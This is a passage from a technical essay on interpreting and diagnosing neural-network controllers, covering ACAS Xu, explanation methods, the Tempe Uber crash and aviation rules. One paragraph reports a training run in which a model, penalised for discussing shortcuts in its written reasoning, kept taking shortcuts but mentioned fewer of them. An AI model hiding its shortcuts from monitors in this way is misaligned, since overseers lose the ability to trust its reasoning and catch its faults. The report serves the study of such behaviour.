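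A proof about the diagrams can support a useful prediction. For example, the advisory is "clear of conflict" at every grid point where a slower intruder follows almost directly behind, on nearly the same heading, at a distance between 8,500 and 62,000 feet.

Reading the whole "strong right" diagram at one node per second would take five and a half days. A person can test whether a particular advisory applies by answering at most 30 questions about the encounter, but a typical question is whether the third bit of the heading number is 1. The answers describe the decision completely and exactly, but a pilot would not accept them as a reason for it.

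The structure did give one general insight. The search for a good order put the questions about τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, last. Boniol and colleagues conclude that τ has little influence on the advisory, and that splitting the networks by τ, as Julian and colleagues did, may not have been the best choice.

### Controllers written as short programs

Code is not automatically readable, though short programs can be. Boniol and colleagues converted their diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C for use on board. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) instead had a language model write controllers as short Python programs. The model receives two of the best programs so far and an instruction to improve on them. A simulator runs and scores each new program, and the good ones go into later prompts.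 The language model takes no part in controlling the plant.

One task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. After about 10,000 attempts, the best program had two rules:

- Within 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of upright, torque = −5 × angle − 0.9 × angular speed.
- Otherwise, apply full torque in the direction in which the pendulum is already moving.

An engineer can see at once that the second rule builds up the swing and the first catches the pendulum at the top, but could still misread a detail. The first term in the code has a plus sign because the program measures the angle in the opposite direction from the angular speed. A reader who doesn't notice this would expect the torque to push the pendulum over.

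Bosio and Mueller want interpretability to include being able to modify a controller and clearly understand the consequences. They tested this on their second task, catching a ball on a string in a cup. The best program had eight inputs and a long chain of conditions. Some conditions could be deleted because they checked for cup positions beyond 0.8, and the cup can only move within 0.25 of the centre. While watching the simulation, they also noticed that the ball often bounced off the side of the cup. They added two lines that lower the cup when the ball is above it, and the program then failed to catch the ball much less often in 10,000 simulated attempts.

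The search took about ten hours on one graphics processor. Bosio and Mueller did not compare these programs with neural networks, so how much performance is lost by using them is unknown. They also read and edited the programs themselves, and they suggest user studies to test how well other people can do so. Both tasks have few inputs, and applying the method to larger systems would take more computing power.

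### Camera input

All these readable controllers receive measurements that already mean something, such as an angle or a distance. In Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues gave the tree the position and velocity of the ball and the position and motion of the paddle, whereas the network it imitated worked from the screen image.

An image can have 150,528 input values, and a question such as "is pixel 5,000 brighter than 0.4?" has no useful meaning for a person. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual solution, in which a trained network first extracts the objects from the image and the controller then works with the list of objects.

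When a controller gets its inputs from a perception network, only the part after that network is readable. A car might follow the rule "brake if a pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead", which anyone can understand. If the network fails to detect the pedestrian, the car does not brake, even though the rule is correct. Bastani and colleagues consider meaningful inputs a reasonable condition for safety-critical systems, because proofs about the plant need them anyway. The condition is reasonable for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But in a car that relies on cameras, another network has to produce such inputs, and that network is still hard to interpret.

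### Explaining one command

If engineers need to keep the network, they can ask which inputs were responsible for a particular command. The simplest method is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the command changes when each input changes slightly.

In the imperfect two-neuron controller, u = −0.05x − 0.55a + 0.55b, the gradient at x = 1 is −0.6, so a small increase in the deviation lowers the command by 0.6 times as much. This is exactly right for every x above 0.09. But extending the same line to x = 0.05 gives a command of +0.0195, which would push the plant the wrong way, while the real command is −0.0025. The gradient at x = 1 doesn't show that the controller behaves differently near zero. An ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons that can each be on or off, may have a great many boundaries where the gradient changes like this.

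Shapley values divide the credit for a command among the inputs. The method starts from a reference state and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, measuring how much each switch changes the command. It does this for every possible order and averages the changes for each input.

Suppose a rover is close to an obstacle and moving fast, and it brakes. The reference state is far away and slow, where it does not brake. Two different rules could be behind this command:

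| | Brake if close **and** fast | Brake if close **or** fast |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credit for speed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What happens if the rover slows down | It stops braking | It keeps braking |

With "and", the command appears only when the second input is switched on, so that input gets all the credit. With "or", the first input gets it. Averaging over both orders gives the same Shapley values for "and" and "or", so a person who sees only those values cannot predict what the rover will do next.

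The values also depend on the reference state, which someone has to choose. Calculating them exactly takes 2⁵ = 32 runs for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. An exact calculation is impossible for an image with thousands of pixels, so programs estimate the values from a sample or treat each group of pixels as one input.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

For images, a local explanation is usually a heat map highlighting the pixels that mattered most. A map that highlights a pedestrian looks convincing, but it may show what a person would expect the network to use rather than what it used.

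In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful map should change completely. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but those from some other popular methods, including guided backpropagation, stayed much the same because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. Passing this test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it is correct.

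Hooker and colleagues used a harder test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the pixels that each method ranked most important, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Both tests used networks that classify images. With a controller, engineers can test an explanation more directly by using it to predict commands in new states and counting how often the predictions are right. The average over all states can be misleading, as it is for accuracy, because the explanation "it never advises a turn" would be right in most ACAS Xu states. Engineers therefore have to measure fidelity separately in the states where the network advises a turn.

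If a global explanation, such as a short list of rules, matched the network in every state, engineers could install the rules and discard the network. An explanation that only approximates the network may well be wrong in the rare, intricate states where the network itself is most likely to fail. It can still help an engineer decide where to test, but a safety case could not rest on it alone.

### Reading individual neurons

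Studying the inside of a network can reveal weaknesses that nobody would think to test for. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes maps of what groups of neurons in an image network respond to. The maps suggested that the network told a wok from a frying pan partly by the presence of noodles. Researchers then added noodles to the corner of frying pan pictures, which fooled the network 45% of the time. The explanation had led to a testable prediction about new inputs.

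Single neurons, however, generally seemed unreadable, because many responded to several unrelated things. Researchers turned to "features", combinations of neurons that a second network is trained to pick out. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how this approach had proved disappointing by 2024 and 2025. Different teams obtained different features from the same model, and the features generally did no better than simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection. In a test similar to Adebayo's, the usual summary scores for features often failed to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights.

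In 2026 several groups returned to studying single neurons in language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can account for what a model does as sparsely as learned features can, that is, with no more units.

In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the opposite view. One famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed V shape found in both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audit counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained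 unexplained.

The progress is smaller than it looks from some headline numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

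Two follow-up studies in November broadly support the claim. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can describe a neuron concisely and predict when it will respond. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. But changing a fact the model had learned usually meant altering many neurons, so describing each neuron separately does not explain how they combine.

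Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar objection to Cammarata's essay. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete understanding, since a neuron that detects pointed objects may do something different in combination with another neuron.

Practical results so far are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, but they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

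Most of this recent work is on language models and the rest is on image networks, so it is uncertain how much of it applies to controllers. Engineers can analyse the two-neuron controller completely. Once they know that both neurons are off within 0.09 of zero, they can see why the plant never settles there. Engineers could examine the correction networks on NASA's F-15 in a similar way, since each had at most ten weights.

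An ACAS Xu network is far smaller than a language model and has only five inputs, all with a physical meaning. A neuron in its first layer checks whether a weighted sum of those inputs exceeds a threshold. Later layers combine these checks, and the result may not correspond to anything that pilots or engineers have a word for. Small size may make the network harder to interpret. Cammarata finds that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. An ACAS Xu network has only 50 neurons per layer to represent all the boundaries between advisories.

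If 2 to 4% of the controller's 300 neurons remained unexplained, as in Qwen3-32B, any of those 6 to 12 neurons might determine the advisory in some encounters. Explained neurons can also behave unexpectedly, because a description of a neuron's main job leaves out what it does occasionally. Tigges and colleagues describe one that responds to "Colorado" and, rarely, to "tornado". Such exceptions may be mere curiosities in a language model, but they are what engineers most need to know about in a controller that must fail less than once in a billion hours.

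## Finding the cause of an error in a control loop

Engineers investigating a misclassified photograph can start from the photograph, but in a control loop, the input at the moment of failure is partly the result of earlier commands. An aircraft may be 400 feet too low because of a command from a minute ago, and every command since then may have been a correct response to a bad situation. In one of the ACAS Xu collisions that Bak and Tran found, the networks had advised right turns for almost a minute beforehand, so an explanation of the last advisory would have covered the wrong moment.

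Feedback also makes it hard to tell cause from effect. If large commands and large deviations occur together in the records, the commands may be causing the deviations or correcting them. A controller can also compensate for a fault so well that the plant's behaviour hardly changes, as with the frozen tail on NASA's F-15.

### From the first deviation to the repair

A diagnosis has six steps:

1. Compare each measurement and each command with a predicted value. A model of the plant predicts the next measurement. A reference, such as the ACAS Xu table, gives the right command.
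2. Find the earliest deviation, because later ones may be its consequences.
3. Decide whether the sensor, the plant, the computer or the network is at fault.
4. If it is the network, find out what inside it produces the wrong command.
5. Repair it.
6. Check that the fault has gone and that no other command has become worse.

Explanations of the network help mainly with steps 4 and 5. Engineers who skip the earlier steps may end up explaining a network that was working correctly.

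Engineers can test a suspected step in a simulator by returning to it, changing the command and letting the run continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) grades diagnoses of failed software agents this way. Each diagnosis must name one step and a better action. A program restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the agent continue alone. It repeats this several times, and the score is the share of replays in which the agent completes its task.

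*ACTER* (2024) describes a program that searches for such changes automatically. A network drove a simulated car on a highway 1,000 times and crashed 247 times. For 89% of the crashes, the program found a change to the last five actions that would have prevented the collision. Simpler methods changed only one action. Changing one the network was uncertain about prevented 53% of the crashes, while changing one it was certain about prevented 15%. In a second task, growing a tomato plant, the figures were 0% and 90%. A network's uncertainty therefore does not reliably show where it went wrong.

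A change that prevents a crash does not always correct a mistake. As *ACTER* points out, a car that had never moved would not have crashed. If a car pulls out too early, braking hard in the last second might prevent a crash, but pulling out too early was still the mistake. To find the mistake, engineers need a specification that gives the right action at each step.

### Four causes of the same error

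Take again the one-variable plant, next x = 1.1x + u, for which the ideal command is u = −0.6x. Someone measures the plant independently and finds that, after starting at x = 1, it has come to rest at 0.099 instead of zero. The imperfect two-neuron network would cause this, because its response near zero is too weak. A sensor that reads 0.0825 too low would also cause it, even if the controller used the ideal formula. The command would then be:

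u = −0.6(x − 0.0825) = −0.6x + 0.0495

The imperfect network gives exactly this command whenever x is above 0.09. In both cases the plant's next position is 0.5x + 0.0495, so it passes through the same positions (1, 0.5495, 0.3243 and so on) and receives the same commands. Nobody could tell which fault was present from the positions and commands alone.

Two more faults produce the same positions with the ideal formula. One is a steady push on the plant of 0.0495 per step, like a crosswind. The other is a computer fault that adds 0.0495 to every command. To separate all four, engineers need a log of the sensor's readings and of the commands that reached the actuator. They can then make two checks. They predict each reading from the one before (1.1 × reading + command) and note the difference, and they rerun the controller on the logged readings using another computer. Once the plant is at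 rest, the results are:

| Fault | Reading | Command | Actual minus predicted reading | Rerun gives the same command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network too weak near zero | 0.099 | −0.0099 | 0 | yes |
| Sensor reads 0.0825 too low | 0.0165 | −0.0099 | 0.00825 | yes |
| Steady push of 0.0495 | 0.099 | −0.0594 | 0.0495 | yes |
| Computer adds 0.0495 | 0.099 | −0.0099 | 0 | no, it gives −0.0594 |

When the network is at fault, both checks pass because the plant behaves as the model predicts and the computer carries out the network's arithmetic correctly. The only error is the network's command, which should be −0.0594 for a reading of 0.099. Engineers can identify the error in this example because they know the ideal formula, but for many trained networks nobody has written one down.

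A log can also be ambiguous. A healthy sensor and a steady push of only 0.00825 would produce the same readings and commands as the biased sensor, but the plant would rest at 0.0165, matching the sensor reading, instead of at 0.099. Only an independent measurement of the plant can distinguish the two cases.

If engineers can experiment, they can start the plant from the other side:

| Step | Weak network, from x = −1 | Biased sensor, from x = −1 |
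|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0000 | −1.0000 |
| 1 | −0.5495 | −0.4505 |
| 2 | −0.3243 | −0.1758 |
| 5 | −0.1272 | 0.0647 |
| 10 | −0.0999 | 0.0979 |
| 50 | −0.0990 | 0.0990 |

With the weak network, the plant stops short of zero on whichever side it started, whereas with the biased sensor it always ends up at +0.099.

They can also test the network without the plant. Near zero, its command changes by −0.05 per unit of input instead of −0.6. A biased sensor would leave this slope at −0.6.

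The fault shows up only when engineers measure the network's slope at zero, where the plant should have been. At 0.099, where the plant has come to rest, the slope is −0.6, which is correct, so a local explanation of the command at that point would reveal nothing wrong.

The error arises in the network because both neurons are off when the input is within 0.09 of zero. Engineers could move both thresholds from 0.09 to zero, which turns the network into the ideal formula and changes no command by more than 0.0495. Or they could strengthen the direct link from input to output, from −0.05 to −0.6, but this doubles the command at x = 1, from −0.55 to −1.10. Both repairs bring the plant to rest at zero, so both would pass a test of the resting point alone.

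### Local gains

The slope test extends to plants with several measurements and commands. Near its target, a plant approximately follows next x = Ax + Bu, where x is now a list of deviations, u is a list of commands, and A and B are tables of numbers (matrices) that describe the plant. A third matrix, K, contains the controller's local gains, meaning how much each command changes when each measurement changes slightly. Small deviations then follow:

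next x = (A + BK)x

The eigenvalues of A + BK are the factors by which the basic patterns of deviation grow or shrink at each step. Small deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, but some grow if any eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1. In the one-variable loop, the factor at zero is 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 with the ideal controller and 1.1 − 0.05 = 1.05 with the weak one.

Local gains can reveal a fault that no single command shows. Suppose a vehicle has a position error p and a speed v, and the command changes its speed:

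next p = p + v

next v = v + u

With u = −0.2p − 0.6v, the eigenvalues have a magnitude of 0.77, so a deviation shrinks by about 23% per step. Suppose a network has instead learned u = −0.2p − 0.1v. The eigenvalues now have a magnitude of 1.05, so the vehicle swings back and forth with a growing error, even though each command looks sensible because it pushes the vehicle back towards the target and resists its motion. Engineers can also use the matrix to find repairs. Raising the speed gain back to 0.6 restores the reduction of about 23% per step. Lowering the position gain to 0.05 also stops the growth, but the error then shrinks by only 2.5% per step.

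Engineers can sometimes trace a failure to a specific part of a small neural network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, for example, traced an oscillation in the F-15 to a single weight by changing the weights one at a time. Bosio and Mueller's claim that engineers cannot do this for a black box such as a neural network is therefore too strong for small networks. For a larger ReLU network with fixed weights, a computer can calculate the local gains exactly at any state where no neuron is right at its threshold, although finding the responsible weights may take more work. In Bosio and Mueller's own pendulum controller, the local gains, 5 and 0.9, are written in one line of code.

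Local gains describe only small deviations around one state. They also do not suit ACAS Xu directly, because a small change in an input usually leaves the advisory unchanged and occasionally replaces it with another. Engineers can instead compare the two best advisory scores. If the best score leads by 0.06, and the lead shrinks by 0.01 for each degree that the intruder's direction changes, the advisory should change after about 6 degrees. This estimate fails if a neuron switches on or off before then.

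### Detecting faults during operation

Engineers can automate part of the diagnosis. Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, designed a monitor that calculates, at every step, the lowest and highest value that each part of the plant's state could have. The calculation uses the plant model, the measurements and known limits on noise and disturbances. From these ranges the monitor makes two checks:

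- The actual command must lie within the range of commands the network could give for the possible inputs.
- The next measurement must lie within the range the monitor predicted one step earlier.

The test used a simulated cruise control that follows another car, with a network of ten neurons in each hidden layer. The command check detected an actuator fault of up to 0.3 metres per second squared, but only when the monitor calculated the network's output range exactly. A faster approximation gave a range wide enough to include the faulty commands. The exact calculation took an average of 0.006 seconds per step, and the controller issued a command every 0.1 seconds.

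The command check missed errors of up to 5 metres in the position reported by the car ahead, because they changed the network's command too little. The measurement check detected these errors. The one-variable network is similarly insensitive near zero, where a sensor error of 0.05 changes the command by only 0.0025. A command outside its range can come from either a faulty actuator or a faulty sensor, so engineers cannot tell from the command check alone which part to replace.

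This monitor cannot detect a mistake the network learned in training, because it calculates the permitted range from the network itself. Any command the network actually computes is always inside that range, even if the command is wrong. The simulation also assumed very little sensor noise, at most a millimetre in the distance between the cars. More noise would widen the ranges and hide more faults.

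A diagnosis can also help the controller recover. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network controller that adapts its layers after a fault. If a separate monitor estimates the fault's severity, engineers can lower the guaranteed limit on the remaining error by adjusting the conventional controller that works alongside the network.

Faulty input data can be harder to notice than a broken part. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study, describes a hypothetical trial in London's airspace in which a network recommends turns and altitude changes to a human controller. The network learned in a simulator with complete data, but in the trial it would depend on live radar and flight plans. If a flight plan is out of date, the recommendations may become unreliable without any obvious sign to the person supervising them.

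A second network in that design estimates how much future reward to expect, and a sudden drop in the estimate could help developers find when a situation began to deteriorate. But the estimate depends on the reward the designers chose. If they gave too little weight to a rare danger, the estimate could stay high while the danger grew.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

The best result for explanations comes from *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025). They trained agents to make coffee in a simple video game, then changed the game world so that the agents failed. Seventy people without special training watched videos of four failures and were asked to identify what had changed. They chose from four objects and four descriptions, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. All participants saw four still images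 from each run, and 37 of them also saw, with each still, a generated picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take the right action.

| Change to the game world | Correct with the pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An object the task did not need was missing | 27% | 3% |
| A needed object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
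| A needed object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference is large, and the group with the pictures took no longer. But the task was easier than a real diagnosis because the cause was always in the surroundings and never in the network. One of the four stills also always showed the moment when the agent first left the best path, so the experimenters had already done much of the work of finding it. And if an object was missing from the world, the picture could show it.

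*ACTER* reports a negative result. Sixty people studied ten simulated highway crashes with explanations, then diagnosed nine new ones without explanations. Both groups' explanations identified the action to change, but only one group's also gave a better action.

| | Shown a better action | Shown only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Found a way to prevent the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

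The fuller explanations did not significantly change performance, but the people who received them were significantly more confident that they understood the car's behaviour.

The two studies are compatible because Singh and colleagues explained the failure that people were looking at, while participants in *ACTER* had to apply what they had learned to new crashes. *ACTER* also had no group without explanations, so it shows only that suggesting a better action added nothing. Both studies are reasons to be cautious about trust. In Singh and colleagues' study, people who saw the pictures trusted the agent more, although it had failed in every video.

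Earlier experiments also had mixed results. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), people were significantly better at recognising a flawed agent when they were shown images of slightly altered game situations in which the agent would act differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) found that such images helped people understand agents' strategies but not choose the right agent for a task. People were dissatisfied with explanations that had helped them, the reverse of the pattern in *ACTER*. Asking users whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor test of whether it helps them.

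Almost all these participants were members of the public, and all the agents were simulated. *ASQ-IT* (2023) came closer to an engineer's task by asking 13 people who had taken a course in AI or machine learning to debug driving agents with planted faults. Each faulty agent combined two networks and switched from one to the other on a trigger, such as being in a certain lane behind another car. This resembles a dormant design fault. With only 13 participants, however, the study could detect only a very large effect.

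A fixed procedure for reviewing errors may help as much as an explanation. *How Far Are We?* (2023), a study of students who used ChatGPT, cites evidence that people find significantly more AI faults and identify them more precisely when they follow a structured review of what happened and why.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's log, which recorded how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

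| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way |
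| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

The car reported no sensor failure and tracked the woman until the impact. Based on the log, the error was probably in the software between the sensors and the brakes. Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating the woman as a new object that was standing still or moving along a lane, although her successive positions showed that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

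A separate rule then made the software wait one second before braking for an emergency it had detected, because Uber was worried about false alarms. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. By then the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown.

The NTSB's official "probable cause" was that the human operator had been looking at a phone and failed to watch the road. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Engineers can use a technical diagnosis to find what to repair, but it explains only part of an accident.

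Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the crash's sensor data through the new version. Uber reported that the new software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

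Recorded data cannot show what the sensors would have measured once the car slowed down, but the margin is wide. A car braking from 44 miles per hour at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared stops in about 28 metres, plus some distance while the braking builds up. The new version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show which repair would have been enough. Uber saw no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour at the time.

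A bit flip is still only the suspected cause of the JetBlue A320's pitch-down in October 2025, because the fault left no trace. A bit flip happens once, so replaying the inputs on a healthy computer gives the correct output. Uber's mistake was part of the design, and the same sensor data would reproduce it on any copy of the old software.

### If one network had done everything

If a single network had driven the Uber car, turning camera images directly into steering and braking commands, the log would have contained the video, the car's speed and the commands. Investigators could have seen that the car did not brake for a woman visible on the video, but they would have had no list of classifications and predicted paths to show where the processing went wrong.

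Investigators could still have experimented. A network with fixed weights gives the same command for the same images, so they could have removed the bicycle from the video, added a crosswalk or brightened the scene, and checked whether the network braked. If it braked only when there was a crosswalk, they would have had a strong hypothesis about the cause. Investigators can run thousands of such experiments. However, edited images may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network, and investigators can't be sure they have tried the right edit.

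A single network would also be harder to repair. Uber's engineers could change the rule that discarded earlier positions, but they would probably have to retrain a single network, which can change its response to every other scene.

Developers can train such a network to output a list of detected objects along with its commands. This list is weaker evidence than the Uber log, which recorded the classifications and predicted paths that the planning software used. A single network's commands may depend on internal signals that never appear in the list, so the list might correctly include a pedestrian who had no effect on the braking command.

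### Written reasoning as a record

The same problem affects driving and robot models that generate a short explanation before they act, such as "pedestrian ahead, slowing down". The text is easy to store and search, and it can help an investigator find the right moment. But it is evidence of the cause only if the command depends on it. Engineers can test this by editing the text. If they replace "pedestrian ahead" with "road clear" and the car still brakes, something other than the text produced the braking.

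Written reasoning can also leave out the cause of an action. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The same risk applies to vehicle controllers, although this model was not one. If developers penalise a driving model for writing that it will pass close to a cyclist, it may still pass just as close but write nothing about it.

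### What to record

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) examined 13,602 documented faults in 40 systems of software agents and found that weak error handling and limited logging often hid the causes of simple mistakes.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning sets recording objectives for aviation. The system should monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, whether its outputs are within their performance limits, and the confidence level of those outputs. Under objective EXP-08, applicants should include these results in the recorded data. Under EXP-09, they should record whatever is necessary to explain the system's behaviour after the event, including its interactions with the user, and provide a way to retrieve the data.

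The paper also describes how applicants could meet EXP-09. Recording should start automatically when the system starts or earlier. The data should be enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and to identify any unexpected behaviour. On an aircraft, the memory must survive a crash and keep its data for a long time without power.

These passages mention inputs and outputs but not the network's internal states. This can be enough for a network with fixed weights, because investigators who have the exact inputs and the same version of the network can recalculate the output of every neuron. They also need the recorded outputs, because a difference between the recorded and recalculated command points to a computer fault. If the network carries information from one step to the next, they also need either its stored state or a record that goes back to the start.

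The amount of data that must be recorded for a replay depends on the network's inputs. ACAS Xu takes seven input values per second, which at four bytes each add up to about 100 kilobytes per hour. For a network that processes 30 images per second, each with 150,528 one-byte values, the total is about 16 gigabytes per hour for a single camera. Ordinary video compression would greatly reduce this, but it alters the images slightly, so a network close to switching between two commands might give a different one in the replay.

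These rules are still changing. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. In such operations, the recording may be the only evidence of what happened. A draft European standard on AI, *prEN 18229-1*, also has a section on events that a system should log to help analyze hazardous situations.

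## Whether interpretability should be required

Recorded data helps investigators after an accident. A harder question is whether developers should have to make a controller understandable before anyone may use it. Aviation authorities have begun to ask for explanations, but as of December 2026 their texts on the subject are still guidance and proposals.

### What the rules ask for now

In Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024), EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how a system produces its results. EASA divides explainability by audience. Developers, certifying authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators want details of the inner workings. Operators, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, want information they can use while they work.

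EASA expects to ask applicants, at every level of automation, to provide explanations for the people who build, approve or investigate a system. The applicant should list who needs explanations, state what each group needs them for, and document the methods that provide them. The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. Their depth will depend mainly on how critical the system is. EASA concedes that this process may not make a neural network's inner workings transparent enough.

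What operators need depends on how much the system does by itself.

| Level | Example | Explanation for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A better display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules |
| 1B | Advice on where to divert | Enough to judge the advice |
| 2A and 2B | Automatic preparation for landing, or a virtual co-pilot | Enough to work together without overload |
| 3A | One person supervising several drones | Enough to decide when to override |
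| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no operator |

A drone that avoids collisions with nobody supervising it would be at Level 3B. Its developers and investigators would still need explanations.

An explanation's usefulness also depends on how much time the pilot has. A pilot with another aircraft 20 seconds away has to turn and has no time to study one. EASA sees no need for a real-time explanation in such moments and no benefit from it, so the explanation can come afterwards. Until then pilots rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls "latent explainability".

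Good explanations would not yet get a network approved for the most critical functions. EASA will at first accept supervised learning only at assurance level C or below, partly because there are no accepted ways yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at higher levels. Issue 02 defers reinforcement learning, but the proposed Issue 03 of June 2026 adds it, along with Level 3 systems.

The formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, containing general requirements on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

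The industry standard is also late. ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to set out how to develop and approve aircraft systems that contain machine learning. When a draft went out for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

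In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan, not a rule. It distinguishes networks that stay fixed from those that keep learning, and favours starting with low-risk uses. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, the FAA and EASA are still developing their guidance.

Outside aviation, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at the three highest of its four integrity levels. *ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, is more permissive. It sorts AI technology into what engineers can assess under existing standards, what they can assess with additional methods, and what they cannot yet assess, and it treats explainability as one of several factors that affect risk. ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254 in September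 to help developers choose among explanation methods. Both ISO/IEC documents are guidance, and neither requires explanations.

Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear on controllers that it classes as high-risk:

- Article 12: the system must be able to log events automatically.
- Article 13: it must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
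- Article 15: it must be suitably accurate and robust. Robustness may come from redundancy, such as a backup.

A developer could comply with all three duties without understanding the network's internal workings. The duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and the later is for products already covered by EU safety law.

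The articles affect aircraft and cars only through each sector's own rules. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the part of the Act that contains these articles.

### The argument for a requirement

The case for a stricter rule has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests cannot show that a controller's dangerous failures are rare enough.
2. Proofs cover only the properties that someone has stated.
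3. Backups miss faults that they share with the network.
4. People who understand how a controller works can predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested.
5. Engineers can gain this understanding.
6. Regulators should therefore require it.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because a regulator could instead keep networks out of the most critical functions, as EASA does for now, or accept other evidence that makes up for what tests, proofs and backups miss.

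### What tests, proofs and backups leave open

Testing can't practically confirm that an airliner's controller meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, because by the 3/n rule that would take three billion failure-free hours. But tests may be enough for controllers with less strict targets. Engineers have tested a reactor's protection software to one failure in 10,000 demands, and Waymo's driving record is already strong evidence about its injury rate.

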